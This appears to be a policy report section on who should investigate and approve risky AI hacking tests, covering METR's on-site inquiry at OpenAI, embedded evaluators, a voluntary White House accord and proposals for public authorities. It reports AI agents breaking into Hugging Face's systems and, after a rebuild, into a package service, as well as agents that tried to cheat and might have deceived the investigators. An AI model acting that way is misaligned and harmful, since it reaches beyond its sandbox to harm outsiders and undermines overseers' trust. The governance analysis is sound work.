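After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

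The researchers arrived on the evening of 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked the attack to its own test, and planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to give them a more complete set of transcripts. In total, they spent six days on site. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They had seven questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs.

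METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the published text notes a removal.

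METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent", and much supports this view. OpenAI let the researchers in while it was still conducting its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice filled gaps they had pointed out. The researchers reached their own view of the agents' motive, which was less flattering than OpenAI's. They also published the terms of the exercise, which outsiders need to judge how independent the work was.

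The scope is the first reason to doubt that it was. An inquiry into the agents' conduct over a few days in July could explain how they tried to cheat, but not why staff who had seen the warnings in May and June let the work continue. OpenAI chose the dates and so kept the most embarrassing part of the story for its own report. METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

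METR also admits that it depends on good relations with developers. Its staff knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. The admission is unusually honest, but readers still cannot tell which judgements would have been different if METR had not needed future invitations.

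Three people working twelve-hour days for six days would have had only about ten minutes for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, all of them extremely long. The researchers therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, including, Axios reports, one that had taken part in the hack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Cotra said they did not believe the agent that took part in the hack had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this.

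So the inquiry is a good precedent for early access and for openness about its terms, but a poor one for independence. A company with more to hide could offer the same terms, choose a quieter week, and still call the result independent.

An outside investigator's dependence on a company for money is easier to remove than its dependence on the company for access. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could have paid for $400,000 of computing itself, but it could not have bought access to OpenAI. On 28 July, the day before its staff arrived, METR published an outline of the questions that a thorough outside investigation should answer and the access it might require. OpenAI was free to decide how much of that access to grant.

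In August, LawAI called for a legal power to investigate. This would largely solve METR's problem, because investigators would not need a developer's invitation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, does not need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. Developers might still cooperate grudgingly if every admission increased their fines. A legislature could pair the power with some protection for companies that cooperate fully, similar to the liability safe harbours that a CSIS panel discussed the same month.

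### Inspectors inside the companies

Both the government and AI developers now call for outside audits. On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the two-page accord asks companies to set up internal controls, including measures to keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways. It also asks for an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the findings and make sure the problems are fixed.

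An audit of controls against unintended hacking should include the environments where developers test hacking. But the accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

Occasional audits are also best suited to things that change slowly. Within two weeks, agents broke into OpenAI's package service and got through it again after a rebuild. An auditor who had visited in the spring would have missed this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues against testing only the finished model, because the trouble behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development and many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

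The nuclear industry has had inspectors of this kind for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own staff, called resident inspectors, at nuclear power plants, and a plant's operator cannot make them leave.

AI companies have begun to invite outside evaluators to work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It is also working with SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in testing advanced models and independent of the company, which includes owning no shares in it.

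The residents' freedom depends on what they may publish. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both can be true, but METR has less freedom than the lack of a veto suggests, because Anthropic had already redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in an assessment of its research that same month.

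OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Even a resident inspector who can enter every room may learn very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results of such access useful. In the inquiry at OpenAI, the researchers could form a theory about the agents' motives from the transcripts, but without access to the research model they could not test it by running the model again with one detail changed. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has also said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

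An inspector also needs something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would work well for test environments. An inspector could refute the claim that "nothing in this sandbox can connect to any address except the model's" in an afternoon, but would have almost nothing to check if the developer claimed only that "our sandbox is secure." Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument does not depend on who does the inspecting.

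Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if a company gives the findings little weight in its decisions. This could easily happen. On 27 June, OpenAI let a run continue despite a correct alarm, and it could also have overruled a resident inspector who could only advise. For tests with reduced safeguards, an inspector therefore needs the authority to halt a run until somebody senior gives written reasons for resuming it.

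### Who should approve a dangerous test

The organisations whose tests went wrong in 2026 decided for themselves whether to run them. The simplest reform would be a review board inside each organisation. Its members would know the systems and could answer within days. They might not be lenient, since many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). But the managers who want a test would appoint the board's members and could overrule them. It would help somewhat if the board reported to independent directors, as the accord suggests for its committee.

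A shared industry standard would at least hold competitors to the same rules. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators could serve as a first draft for hacking tests. But the six signatories do not include Moonshot, or Irregular and UK AISI, which both ran tests that reached outsiders. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic, which has called for a slower race, is currently winning it. Cotra told Axios that the field needs rules that somebody enforces "uniformly and fairly", and a group of developers is badly placed to do that.

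Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a public authority with real power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. VandeHei and Allen report that the government could block training as well as releases. The power to block training matters because OpenAI's research model would not have been covered by a power over releases alone. Neither power clearly covers the evaluation of a finished model, so UK AISI could still have connected Mythos 5 to the internet in July without asking anyone.

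Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a much weaker draft bill that Anthropic had earlier circulated in Congress. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. None of the 2026 intrusions came near that threshold. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and, within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, report any risk that met the threshold.

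*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November outline is also stronger than the draft on state law. The draft would have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a floor, a position that *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports. But an essay commits a company to less than a bill does, so the draft may be the better guide to what Anthropic would accept in practice.

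David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. In remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he argues that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a big developer with a single family of models can absorb but a business building many small custom models cannot. Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

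That reply is fair, but an industry can thrive while its small companies disappear. Sacks objects more specifically to the draft bill's threshold, which would class a model as frontier once its training passed 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point, because a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, and California's law starts at ten times as many operations. Hashim thinks the draft is too weak and Sacks thinks it is too broad, and both may be right. Fixed costs could hurt small developers, while the high bar for blocking a model could leave the largest ones almost untouched.

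### Four practical problems

The table compares the three ways to approve a test. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has yet tried any of these ways on AI research at scale.

| Problem | Internal board | Industry standard | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers depend on the reviewed | Severe | Considerable, since developers write the rules | Slight if it has its own budget and right of entry |
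| Expertise is scarce | Slight at large developers | Slight | Severe at first |
| Approval delays useful tests | Days | Days | Possibly months |
| Small groups bear the cost | Considerable, since few colleagues are free to review | Considerable if large developers write it for themselves | Depends on whether duties follow the hazard |

A public authority would lose its main advantage if developers chose and paid the people who did its inspections. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay, provided the fee did not depend on the results. This prevents a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but the developer could still decline to hire a strict evaluator again. A safer arrangement would have developers pay into a common fund and the authority assign the evaluators.

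Finding enough competent people is harder. METR has staff inside Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's new assessors, and led the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and UK AISI has chosen it to review AISI's July test. METR once explained, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Relying on one organisation for so much is risky even if it is very good, because its blind spots will recur everywhere it works. Irregular's mistaken setting spread to three developers in much the same way.

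A new authority would have to hire from the same small pool. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an OpenAI proposal under which an evaluator could not block deployment, and finds that most of what the system would need, including institutions to do the assessing, does not exist yet. Anthropic's rival proposal of June 2026 would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests, and is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. That would need even more skilled people, because wrongly blocking a model would be expensive and wrongly permitting one could be dangerous.

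Delay is a serious objection because many of these tests protect the public. After its July incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations for about two months, leaving Britain knowing less than it otherwise would have about what new models could do. However, a late test leaves the public exposed only if the developer can proceed with the model in the meantime. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, which would give reviewers time to work before the developer moves ahead.

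An authority could also avoid most of the delay by ruling on parts of a test separately. It could approve running the test in a sealed network within a day or two, after somebody had confirmed the isolation, and take longer over a request for a live connection. If that second decision were slow, researchers would lose some realism but still learn most of what they wanted to know about the model's skill.

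Fixed costs would burden universities and small groups most. Suppose an outside review costs $200,000. That is 0.04% of annual revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but it might exceed a university team's whole budget for the study. Most of these teams would not need an outside review if the requirement depended on how hazardous the experiment is. On the illustrative scale for AI experiments, a team that studies a released model with its safeguards on and simulates every tool scores at most 2 points and needs only its own checks. A small group that wants to give a live connection to a capable model without refusals should face the same review as OpenAI, because the people the model could reach are in just as much danger. Public money could pay for that review when the research is worth doing.

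### When a government evaluator's own test fails

A public authority can make the same mistakes as a company. UK AISI employs some of the people best qualified to approve a hacking test, but if it had been the approving authority in July, it would have approved its own plan for an open connection.

Several organisations examined the July failure or agreed to, but each had some tie to the institute or the model. UK AISI investigated itself, and Anthropic assessed its own model's behaviour. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with the repairs, is part of the same government. METR is more detached, but it would do its review by invitation, as it did at OpenAI. The institute deserves credit for inviting METR, because a more secretive one might not have, and a government body can cite national security to justify silence, which most companies cannot.

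The first remedy is to keep whoever runs a test from approving it. The draft American biosafety rules already bar committee members from reviewing their own projects, and the same rule could apply to an entire institute. UK AISI could run hacking tests and advise on other people's, while a separate office decided whether to approve AISI's own riskiest tests.

A legislature could assign investigations to an auditor that answers to it and not to ministers. Britain's National Audit Office examines public spending on Parliament's behalf, and GAO does similar work for Congress. GAO's purchases of radioactive material suggest that such an office can competently investigate a hazardous technical subject. A British auditor would need to borrow AI specialists, perhaps from another country's institute, such as Singapore's, whose staff do not depend on British ministers for their jobs. The British government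 might refuse to show these specialists secret material, so investigators with British clearance would have to handle some questions.

The auditor would itself need checking, as would whoever checked it, but an auditor that runs no dangerous tests cannot let an agent loose on the internet. The worst it can do is publish a bad report, which others can correct if they have the evidence. This is also a reason against giving final authority to an organisation such as METR, which tests powerful models itself.
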